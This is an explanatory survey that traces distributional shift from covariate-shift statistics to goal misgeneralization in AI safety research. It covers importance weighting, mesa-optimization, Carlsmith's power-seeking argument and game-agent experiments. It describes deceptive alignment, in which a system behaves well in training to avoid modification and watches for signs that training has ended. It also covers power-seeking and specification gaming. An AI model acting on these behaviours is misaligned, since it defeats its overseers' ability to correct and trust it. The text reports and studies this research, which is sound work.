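# Distributional shift, from covariate shift in statistics to goal misgeneralization in AI

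## Covariate shift and dataset shift in statistics, 2000 to 2012

Distributional shift, also known as dataset shift, occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between the data used to fit a predictive model and the data to which it is later applied. For example, the developers of a spam filter collect email for some years and mark each message as spam or not, and the filter learns which words go with spam. When spammers change what they write, the filter still applies the pattern from the old messages, so more of the new spam gets through.

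The idea later mattered for AI because training can correct a system's behavior only in situations that arise during training. Safety researchers began to ask whether a system that behaves well in those situations might competently pursue an unintended goal in unfamiliar ones.

The statistical work starts from a narrower case, covariate shift. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, considered problems in which the inputs, or covariates, follow one distribution in the observed data and another in the population of interest. For input x and output y, the training distribution p_train(x) differs from the distribution in use, p_test(x), while p(y|x), the probability of each output given the input, stays the same. This happens routinely in sample surveys, because the sampling scheme determines who answers, and in designed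 experiments, because the researcher picks the inputs.

### Why the best fit depends on the inputs

Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a statistical model, picks the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. It adds up one log-likelihood term per observation, so regions of the input space with many observations have more influence on the fit. This does no harm if the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outputs. Those parameters are best at every input, so it doesn't matter which inputs are common.

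No parameter setting makes a misspecified model correct for every input. Maximum likelihood fitting allows the largest errors where training inputs are rare, and those inputs may be common when the model is used.

Shimodaira corrects for the shift by multiplying each log-likelihood term by the importance weight w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x). The average test loss is the sum, over all inputs, of p_test(x) times the expected loss at x. The expected loss at x depends only on p(y|x), so it is the same in training and testing. Since p_test(x) equals p_train(x) times w(x), the weighted average loss over the training data is an unbiased estimate of the average test loss. With enough data, the weighted fit approaches the best parameters for the test inputs even though the model is wrong.

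Weighting increases the variance of the fit, because a few observations with large weights can dominate it and make it depend heavily on their noise. For moderate samples, Shimodaira recommended partial weighting, for example with a tempered weight w(x)^λ, where λ lies between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). The analyst chooses λ by an information criterion, which estimates the loss when the model is used by adding a penalty for variance to the weighted training error.

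*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) collected much of the research that followed. In one chapter, Kanamori and Shimodaira simulate fitting a straight line to data from a cubic curve, y = −x + x³ plus noise. The 100 training inputs center on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the inputs in use center on 0 and spread less widely. The cubic is almost straight over that smaller region. Weighting discounts the training points far from it, so the fitted line is close to the one that ordinary least squares gives on 100 fresh observations from the new distribution. The information criterion gave λ = 0.56.

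### A worked example with three inputs

In a simple example, the input x takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, y equals x² exactly, and the analyst fits a straight line by least squares, so the model is misspecified. The three inputs have probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 in training, and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 in use.

Without weights, the best line for the training inputs is y = 1.63x − 0.21. At x = 2 it predicts 3.05, but the true value is 4. Inputs with x = 2 are rare in training, so the mean squared error there is only about 0.19. In use, x = 2 comes up almost half the time, and the mean squared error rises to about 0.49.

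The importance weights are 0.22 for x = 0, 1 for x = 1 and 4.5 for x = 2. Weighted least squares gives a steeper line, which misses by more at x = 0 but by much less at x = 2, and its error in use is about 0.19. But weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which statisticians commonly measure as the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. Here, a thousand weighted observations are equivalent to roughly four hundred ordinary ones. Taking the square root of each weight (tempering with λ = 0.5) recovers most of the accuracy and reduces the effective sample size by less.

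| Weighting | Fitted line | Prediction at x = 2 (truth: 4) | Mean squared error in use | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 1.63x − 0.21 | 3.05 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Tempered (λ = 0.5) | 2.00x − 0.51 | 3.49 | 0.25 | 76% |
| Full (λ = 1) | 2.37x − 0.95 | 3.79 | 0.19 | 40% |

The errors in the table are calculated for unlimited data. In a sample of 20, on average only two observations would have x = 2, and under full weighting those two would carry about 45% of the total weight. If a sample had no observations at x = 2, the line would be fitted only to those at x = 0 and x = 1.

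### Whether a better model makes weighting unnecessary

An analyst who fitted a parabola instead of a line would recover y = x² with or without weights. Amos Storkey based a general objection on this point in the opening chapter of the 2009 volume. If a model of p(y|x) is right, a change in the distribution of x does not affect its predictions, just as a stranger's smoking habits do not alter anyone else's risk of lung cancer. Weighting helps a straight-line fit only because it discounts most of the data, which makes the line a local approximation. Storkey considered the gain computational, since a simple model with weights can be used in place of a richer model that fits everywhere.

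Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, had already answered a version of this criticism. Very flexible models have high variance, so in practice researchers must choose a model that is no more complex than it needs to be. They usually do this by cross-validation, fitting each candidate model on part of the training data and measuring its error on the rest. Under covariate shift, the held-back inputs also come from the training distribution rather than the test distribution, so the error estimate is biased. On this view, the weights are still needed to choose a model, even if they aren't needed to fit the chosen one.

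*Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) gives evidence that the bias can be large. The researchers fitted straight lines to a wavy curve, with training inputs around 1 and test inputs around 2, and used cross-validation to choose λ. Over 1,000 runs with 150 training points each, ordinary cross-validation led to an average test error of 0.356. Applying importance weights to the held-back errors reduced this to 0.077, close to the 0.069 that the best choice of λ in each run would have given. This was a toy problem with a deliberately poor model, so the size of the gap is not necessarily typical.

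Recent theory supports Storkey when the model is correct. Shimodaira had shown that, in this case, no weighting improves on unweighted maximum likelihood as the sample size approaches infinity. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extended the result to finite samples above a certain size and to all methods in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They proved that, for a broad class of well-specified parametric models, no method improves on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also proved that weighting is optimal in certain misspecified cases if the weights are bounded.

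Shift can still make unweighted fitting less accurate. In their error bound, the excess loss in use is proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the sample size. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training inputs and the inputs in use, which measure how precisely data of each kind would determine the model's parameters. If the outputs in the three-input example are noisy and the analyst fits a parabola, the trace is 5.7, compared with 3 without shift, so reaching the same accuracy takes nearly twice as much data. If x = 2 had a training probability of 0.001, the trace would be about 450. Unweighted fitting would still be optimal in the theorem's sense, but its predictions could be poor.

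### Other kinds of dataset shift

Covariate shift allows only the inputs to change. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues used "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and Storkey's chapter sorts such changes by their causes. The main types are these:

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs | A public smoking ban changes people's habits, but not the cancer risk that goes with a given habit |
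| Prior probability shift | How common each output is | Spam becomes a smaller share of all email, while spam messages look the same as before |
| Sample selection bias | Which cases enter the training data, depending on their outputs | A survey at a train station misses busy commuters who refuse to stop |
| Domain shift | How someone measures or records the inputs | A camera moves from a well-lit place to a dark one |
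| Source component shift | The mix of sources behind the data | A retailer starts buying more of a product from one factory and less from another |

Storkey also listed imbalanced data, a shift that analysts create on purpose when they discard common cases so that a model can learn about rare ones.

The distinctions matter because each correction assumes that something stays fixed. Under prior probability shift, p(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each output, stays fixed. Suppose a word appears in 80% of spam and 10% of other email. If half of all email is spam, a message containing that word has a 0.89 probability of being spam. If the share of spam falls to one in ten, the probability drops to 0.47, even though the word is as common in each kind of email as before. Because p(y|x) has changed, weights based on the inputs alone would not correct the error. The right correction is to replace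 the old share of spam in Bayes' rule with the new one, which must be estimated if it is unknown.

An analyst cannot always tell from the data which type of shift is present, or whether any shift has occurred. Storkey warned that methods which allow for shift can do worse than ordinary ones when there is none. He considered it negligent not to check a model in its real setting, except for one-off predictions such as elections. Even a few correct outputs from the new setting provide a lot of information about the change.

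### Inputs that training leaves out

Even under covariate shift, where the rule to be learned never changes, importance weighting requires training data that covers every input that can occur at test time. If the training data in the three-input example no longer includes x = 2, the importance weight at that point is 0.45 divided by zero, which is undefined. The rules y = x and y = x² both fit the remaining data perfectly, since both give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but at x = 2 they predict 2 and 4 respectively.

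Reweighting cannot distinguish between these rules, because each has zero error at every training input, so any weighted sum of its errors is also zero. More data of the same kind would not help either. Every curve of the form y = x + c·x(x − 1) passes through both training points, and varying c can produce any prediction at x = 2.

Importance weighting therefore requires p_train(x) to be above zero wherever p_test(x) is, a condition mathematicians call absolute continuity. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) imposes the same condition. Where it fails, the weight is infinite, which Feng and Tian (2024) describe in their teaching slides, *Lecture 3*, as "not fixable in general". The 2007 cross-validation experiment tested what its paper calls "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where training samples are few but not absent.

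Sparse training data in the region of the test inputs also harms learning, well before coverage reaches zero. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that when training and test inputs overlap poorly enough, no amount of smoothness in the relation between inputs and outputs restores a fast rate of learning, even though smoothness prevents abrupt changes between nearby points.

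In practice the analyst has to estimate the weights from samples of both sets of inputs. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing works badly when inputs have many dimensions, so Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) devised a way to estimate the ratio directly. In another chapter of the 2009 volume, Shai Ben-David doubted that any such estimate could be reliable without further assumptions about which distributions are possible.

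Ben-David also gave an extreme example of what can go wrong. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 if the 100th decimal digit is 1, and 0 otherwise. Training uses only numbers with label 1, and testing uses only numbers with label 0. This is covariate shift because the labeling rule is the same in both. The two sets of numbers are so finely interleaved that no cut-off point separates them. A model that always answers 1 is right on every training example but wrong on every test example.

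Where the training data do not cover the test inputs, predictions have to rely on an assumption about the true relation. An analyst who knows that the relation is a straight line can fit it at x = 0 and x = 1 and extend it safely to x = 2. If the analyst is mistaken and the relation is y = x², the same procedure predicts 2 instead of 4, even though the line fits both training points exactly. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models with very many parameters are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. But a more flexible family also contains more rules that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere, which researchers later studied in neural networks as underspecification. The rule that the fitted model follows then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to favor some rules over others that fit equally well.

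## From wrong predictions to wrong objectives, 2016 to 2021

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, brought the statistical work on shift into a research agenda for AI safety. The paper covers accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that comes from poor design, and proposes five problems that researchers could already study by experiment. One of these, "Robustness to Distributional Change", is about systems that receive inputs unlike their training data.

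### Silent and confident errors

In the paper's setup, developers train a model on one distribution, p₀, and deploy it on another, p*. They have many labeled examples from p₀ but few or none from p*. The model should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

The statistical papers had mostly pursued the first aim. Amodei and colleagues stressed the second, because a model that fails under shift often gives no sign of it. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. Some of the authors had seen this in systems they had trained. If a medical classifier makes a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, a doctor might never review the case. Safety checks that depend on a trained model, such as a vision system that confirms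 a route is clear, can fail in the same way.

The paper's running example is a fictional cleaning robot. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors may use the same harsh materials in an office and do a lot of damage. It might also try to wash an office pet with soap if it has never come across a pet before.

In both cases the robot has the objective its designers intended. The paper sorts its five problems by what went wrong in the design and puts distributional shift among the cases where the formal objective is correct but the system acts on bad beliefs. The robot misperceives or misjudges the situation, and better information about pets would correct the mistake.

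### What the agenda took from statistics

The first remedy the paper considers is importance weighting, with weights p*(x)/p₀(x), for which it cites Shimodaira's 2000 paper and the 2009 volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. For detecting change, it cites work by Yoshinobu Kawahara and Masashi Sugiyama that applies density-ratio estimation to time series.

They found the method limited in two ways. One is variance, which is very large or even infinite unless p₀ and p* are close, and this can happen even when the training data cover every possible input. Suppose a single input follows a normal distribution with the same mean in training and in use, but with a standard deviation of 1 in training and 1.5 in use. The weights then have infinite variance, because extreme inputs are so much more common in use.

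The problem gets worse as inputs gain more features. If the mean of one normally distributed feature moves by half a standard deviation, weighting still leaves an effective sample about 78% of the original size. If 100 independent features each move by that amount, the effective sample falls to about one 70-billionth of the original. Images and recordings have far more than 100 features, although those features are not independent.

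The other limitation is that developers often can't test the assumption of covariate shift, because they lack correct outputs from the new setting. Amodei and colleagues considered this especially troubling for safety, since a false assumption could lead to silent failures. Developers could instead assume prior probability shift, as in the spam example. That assumption is easier to test because it has consequences for the inputs, which they can observe. But methods of this kind are even more fragile when the model is misspecified.

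The paper then reviews several alternatives:

- **Partially specified models.** The analyst assumes only part of the relation between inputs and outputs. In linear regression, for example, it is enough to assume that the noise averages zero at every input, whatever its distribution. The same line then minimizes squared error for any distribution of inputs. The assumption still has to be true, and it fails for a straight line when the real relation is y = x².
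- **Estimating error without labels.** Suppose two equally accurate classifiers answer a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently. If they agree on 82% of new inputs, each is right 90% of the time, provided that they do better than chance. If agreement falls to 58%, their accuracy has fallen to 70%. The estimate is too optimistic if the classifiers tend to make the same errors, which is likely if they learned from the same data.
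- **Training on several distributions.** A model that works on many different training sets may also work on a new one. One of the authors had found this in speech recognition. Developers would still need to test the model on data substantially different from all of those sets.
- **Responding to unfamiliar inputs.** A system that detects an unfamiliar input can ask a person, fall back on a cautious policy, or gather more information, for example by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room.

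Asking a person helps only if the system detects the problem and the person is ready to act. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared other parts of the agenda with real accidents, including a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The car gave no warning, and the driver had relied too heavily on the automation.

### Objectives that match only in training

Three years after the agenda appeared, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examined what would happen if training produced a system with an objective of its own.

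"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A planning program is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, searches for parameters that score well on a training objective, which the paper calls the base objective. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

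Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training picks the parameters θ that maximize the expected value of O_base(π_θ), where the policy π_θ is the behavior that scores best on O_mesa. The base objective therefore influences which mesa-objective the model learns only through behavior on the training data. If two mesa-objectives lead to the same behavior there, training does not select for the intended one.

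For example, developers might reward an agent for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. The agent may learn to reach doors or to reach red things. In mazes with blue doors and red objects, an agent that learned to reach red things will travel efficiently to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned and describe pseudo-alignment as one particular way to fail under distributional shift.

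Part of this problem carries over from statistics. The goals "reach the door" and "reach something red" agree on every training maze, just as y = x and y = x² agree at x = 0 and x = 1. Reweighting the mazes cannot separate the two goals, so which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias. A wrong curve only gives a wrong number at x = 2, but an agent with the wrong goal still navigates skillfully and uses that skill to reach the wrong thing.

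A cleaning robot in this paper makes a different kind of mistake. One version of the robot has the objective of sweeping dusty floors as many times as possible, which keeps the floors clean in training. If it later gets the chance to scatter the dust again, it will do so and go on sweeping. Better information would not prevent this, because the robot already predicts correctly what scattering the dust will do.

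Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons to expect such proxy goals. When many objectives fit the training data equally well, most of them are unintended, and some are probably simpler than the intended one. A proxy can also save computation. Humans avoid pain directly, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

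Richer feedback does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the reward depends on a lamp, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button and wait ten seconds. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button. But a system that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes lamplight, so training based only on behavior cannot favor one over the other.

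"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes deceptive alignment, in which an advanced system might learn the base objective and behave well in training only to avoid modification. Such a system would look for evidence that training had ended, and almost any distributional shift between training and deployment could provide it. The paper argues that the underlying problem is the failure to align the system, and that the shift only reveals it.

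The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its authors believed that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they left open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

### Carlsmith's account of alignment

Carlsmith (2021) took up the idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* but did not require a system to represent its objective explicitly. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, released it in April 2021, and posted it as a preprint in 2022.

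Carlsmith defines misaligned behavior as unintended behavior that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. If an AI system tries to make money for its owner on the stock market and misjudges a share price, its behavior is unintended but not misaligned. Misaligned behavior is typically competent, and he compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He admits that he has no rigorous way to draw this line and doubts that doing so will always be easy.

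A system is fully aligned if it does not behave in misaligned ways on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if it does not do so on any input it actually receives. The agent that seeks red things is practically aligned if the door is the only red object in every maze it encounters, but it is not fully aligned. Carlsmith thinks practical alignment is what ultimately matters. Full alignment is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting or controlling the inputs.

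His main concern is misaligned power-seeking, and he divides the task of preventing it into two parts. Designers must ensure that the system's objectives do not lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, X. They and other decision-makers must then keep the system's inputs within X. The larger X is, the less they need to restrict the inputs.

Carlsmith writes mostly about inputs and seldom about distributions, so the connection to distributional shift is partly interpretation. On this reading, leaving X is like moving outside the region that the training data cover. But X may be larger than that region, because a system can generalize correctly to inputs it was not trained on.

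His definitions are also stricter than a standard based on average performance. An input with a probability of one in a million has almost no effect on average test loss, but a system that handles ten million inputs will receive it about ten times. Under his definitions, one case of misaligned behavior makes the system practically misaligned.

Carlsmith writes that inputs in deployment would ideally come from the same distribution as those in training. He thinks this will be very difficult to arrange, because the world changes and the system's own actions change it. Deployment also gives a system more influence than training does, and a sophisticated system might recognize that difference.

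### Problems with proxies and problems with search

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways designers can end up with the wrong objective. One is "problems with proxies," which arise when they train a system on a measure that only correlates with what they want. In one boat-racing game, developers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Researchers call this specification gaming. It can happen without a shift between training and deployment, because the reward is already wrong in training.

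"Problems with search" can arise even if the reward captures the intended behavior perfectly. Designers search for a system that scores well, and the system they find may have a different objective that happened to produce good scores. In Carlsmith's example, designers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in all the training data. The system may learn to find the arrow instead, in which case it will go to the arrow in a new maze even if the exit is elsewhere.

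Distributional shift matters most in this case, since the error is invisible until the arrow and the exit are in different places. Carlsmith credits Hubinger and colleagues as the main inspiration for this part of his argument. He adds that proxy goals may give faster feedback than the true objective, which makes them easier to learn. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must complete many correct steps in a row before it earns any reward, so developers get better results by also rewarding it for finding things it cannot predict.

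Carlsmith called it an open empirical question how often search will produce the wrong objective. Designers might look for inputs that expose a bad objective, or learn to read objectives from a network's internal states. They could also limit a system's skills, give it only short-term goals, or restrict its options, as an employer might keep a contractor out of the company's bank account. Carlsmith expected some of these measures to help, but doubted that they would keep working as systems became more capable.

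### From a wrong objective to catastrophe

A wrong objective is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when it should also supply town B. This behavior is misaligned and may be very harmful, but the system is not trying to gain power or resist correction.

His argument therefore concerns systems with three further properties. They have advanced capabilities, outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They engage in agentic planning, using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, which means that their models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans.

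The hypothesis linking such systems to power-seeking is known as instrumental convergence. Money, computing resources and continued operation are useful for almost any objective. Carlsmith argues that a strategically aware system that plans in pursuit of a problematic objective will by default seek power in at least some circumstances. He cites a rudimentary example from an OpenAI experiment with simulated hide-and-seek, in which agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps even though the reward depended only on who could see whom.

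He presents this as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might instill planning habits that exclude power-seeking, even in a system with other bad objectives. He thinks this would be a "delicate dance", since the system would have to consistently ignore useful plans it could recognize.

Critics had also objected that humans seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI systems do not share. Carlsmith replies that the argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on a comparison with humans. He gives more weight to the possibility that designers could train AI systems not to seek power, something evolution never did with humans. He lists instrumental convergence and the concepts of agency behind it among the parts of his argument most likely to mislead.

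The full argument has six premises. Carlsmith gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building systems with the three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Practically aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
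| Some deployed systems meet inputs on which they seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He called these numbers unstable and subjective. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

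Distributional shift matters mainly for the third and fourth premises, which depend on how systems behave on inputs outside training and whether they encounter such inputs. Raising the third premise's probability from 40% to 80% would double the overall probability to about 10%. Carlsmith hesitated over this premise because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless systems actively concealed them.

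### The objection from weak evidence

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, examined how much evidence supported arguments like Carlsmith's. It draws on published work and on interviews with six researchers, none of whom was a skeptic about existential risk.

Hadshar identifies distributional shift as the mechanism behind goal misgeneralization and treats the many documented cases of shift as a reason to expect it. But most of those cases are wrong predictions by systems with no evident goals, so the inference needs a further step. Direct evidence of goal misgeneralization was weak in October 2023. All the examples Hadshar found came from demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and test data, and none had caused real-world harm. The examples also showed only behavior, and an agent that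 goes to the wrong place may have learned a wrong goal or may be following a simple rule that involves no goal.

The review also raises a difficulty for the argument's later steps. Outside a maze, a system with the wrong goal often looks incompetent. One medical system learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign that a tumor was malignant, so it failed at diagnosis on more varied images. Developers are unlikely to deploy a system that fails so visibly.

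Carlsmith gives a partial reply in his report, that developers may deploy a system whose objective fails only on inputs their tests leave out, or may knowingly take the risk because the system is profitable. Hadshar adds that the systems of 2023 may not have been goal-directed enough to show the problem clearly, and that if a capable system behaves as though it has the wrong goal, it is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever its internal workings.

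Hadshar found that the theoretical evidence for power-seeking was stronger than the empirical evidence. Researchers had proved that, in a standard mathematical model of decision-making, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open. But Hadshar found no convincing example of a real-world AI system seeking power in the way Carlsmith feared. Language models had produced text expressing a willingness to do so, but this might only reflect similar text in their training data. Hadshar concluded that the evidence was "concerning but inconclusive" and neither established nor ruled out a large existential risk.

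## Experiments that showed goal misgeneralization, 2021 to 2022

The first experiments on goal misgeneralization used small video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The researchers then changed one feature of each game and watched what the agents did. An early version of the paper from 2021 used the term "objective robustness failure".

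Langosco and colleagues distinguished two ways an agent can fail in a new setting. In capability misgeneralization, the agent becomes incompetent, for example by getting stuck. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them for an unintended goal, even though the reward in training was correct. They considered goal misgeneralization more dangerous because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can steer toward very bad outcomes.

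### Running past the coin

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels they put the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

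They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and higher percentages helped more. As a baseline, they measured how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level collected it more often than that, so they did not ignore it entirely.

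The agent might have learned to reach the end wall rather than to run right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept moving right every time it got there (n = 114).

The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. In a separate test on 950 images, whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to the estimate. The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall rather than the coin, while the agent had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

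### Mazes, keys and chests

In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on the corner unless the region was quite large.

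A second maze experiment resembles Carlsmith's example of the green arrow. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places. In testing, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow things, and the training mazes were consistent with either goal.

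In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found that "prefers yellow" describes this behavior poorly. A network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels. A yellow object shows up in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find it through either one.

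In one experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the training 100 times and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's initial values and the training levels. Most of the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when given a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem. They attribute much of the apparent color preference to an arbitrary choice of color channel. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape generally mattered more than color in its mazes.

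The last game rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons that showed its inventory.

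### A definition using agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell an agent pursuing the wrong goal from a broken one. They adapted a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can explain a system either by its mechanism or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Both explanations are about equally simple for a thermostat. But a mechanical description of a network that plays Go is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot of the network's behavior.

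The test compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did. An agent chooses actions that serve some goal, while a device follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. The quantity p_agt(τ) is the probability of the trajectory if the system is an agent, averaged over possible goals. Similarly, p_dev(τ) is its probability if the system is a device, averaged over possible rules. Both averages use prior weights, which the researcher must choose. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories,

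p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The researchers tested this definition on four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a lower number means the explanation fits better, and the last column assumes that agents and devices are equally likely beforehand.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
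| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classified all four correctly, but this was an easy test. The researchers wrote the paths themselves to imitate each kind of behavior, so no trained network was involved. Their devices also reacted only to the type of square in front of them. A device with access to its own coordinates could store a table of moves leading to the old position, which might reduce the agent explanation's advantage.

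Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible prior weights for goals are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They inferred the CoinRun agent's goal informally from its behavior, without using the calculation.

### A broader definition and more examples

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out that two settings of a model's parameters can both score well on the training data but behave differently on new inputs. Training can return either one. If it returns the one that behaves badly on new inputs, the model misgeneralizes. This counts as goal misgeneralization if the model competently pursues a goal other than the intended one.

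They call this goal misgeneralization if the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting, but its behavior fits some other goal. The model has a capability if a small amount of further tuning would bring it out. Its behavior fits a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. The definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or have desires.

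This definition applies to more than game-playing agents, and the paper gives several examples:

- **Following the wrong partner.** An agent has to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training it shares the environment with an expert that does this correctly, and it learns to follow the expert. When the researchers replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that uses the wrong order, the agent follows it and collects negative reward. The agent can observe this reward, so it has the information it would need to stop.
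- **Collecting shields.** An agent earns reward for apples and loses it when monsters attack. Shields destroy monsters, so they are valuable early on. Training episodes are short, and monsters are nearly always present. In longer episodes the agent keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone, when it should be collecting apples.
- **Asking unnecessary questions.** The researchers gave the language model Gopher examples of arithmetic with two unknown variables, in which it had to ask for their values before answering. It also handled one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked for the sum of 6 and 2, it replied "What's 6?"

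In the last case, the "training data" are only examples in a prompt, and the supposed goal of asking at least one question before answering might more simply be called a habit.

The paper's most realistic example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave informative answers to questions about how to commit crimes, which its developers had not intended. Shah and colleagues left open two explanations. The model may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with harmful ones. Or the people rating its answers may also have rewarded informative answers to harmful questions, in which case the feedback was at fault.

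The second explanation would make it specification gaming, like the boat that circled to hit the same green blocks. A system that games its specification scores well on the reward its designers wrote, while one that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly. The CoinRun agent, for example, got few points in the test levels under the same reward rule used in training. Telling the two failures apart in InstructGPT's case would require knowing how raters had judged similar answers.

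Researchers designed most of these examples to produce the failure. They picked an obvious proxy, made it match the intended goal in training, and then tested the system where the two differed. As Shah and colleagues recognize, such demonstrations show that goal misgeneralization can happen but not how often it happens when developers are trying to avoid it. The systems are also old. The maze networks had about 3.5 million parameters, and even Gopher and InstructGPT are several generations behind the models of 2026.

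### Underspecification and training diversity

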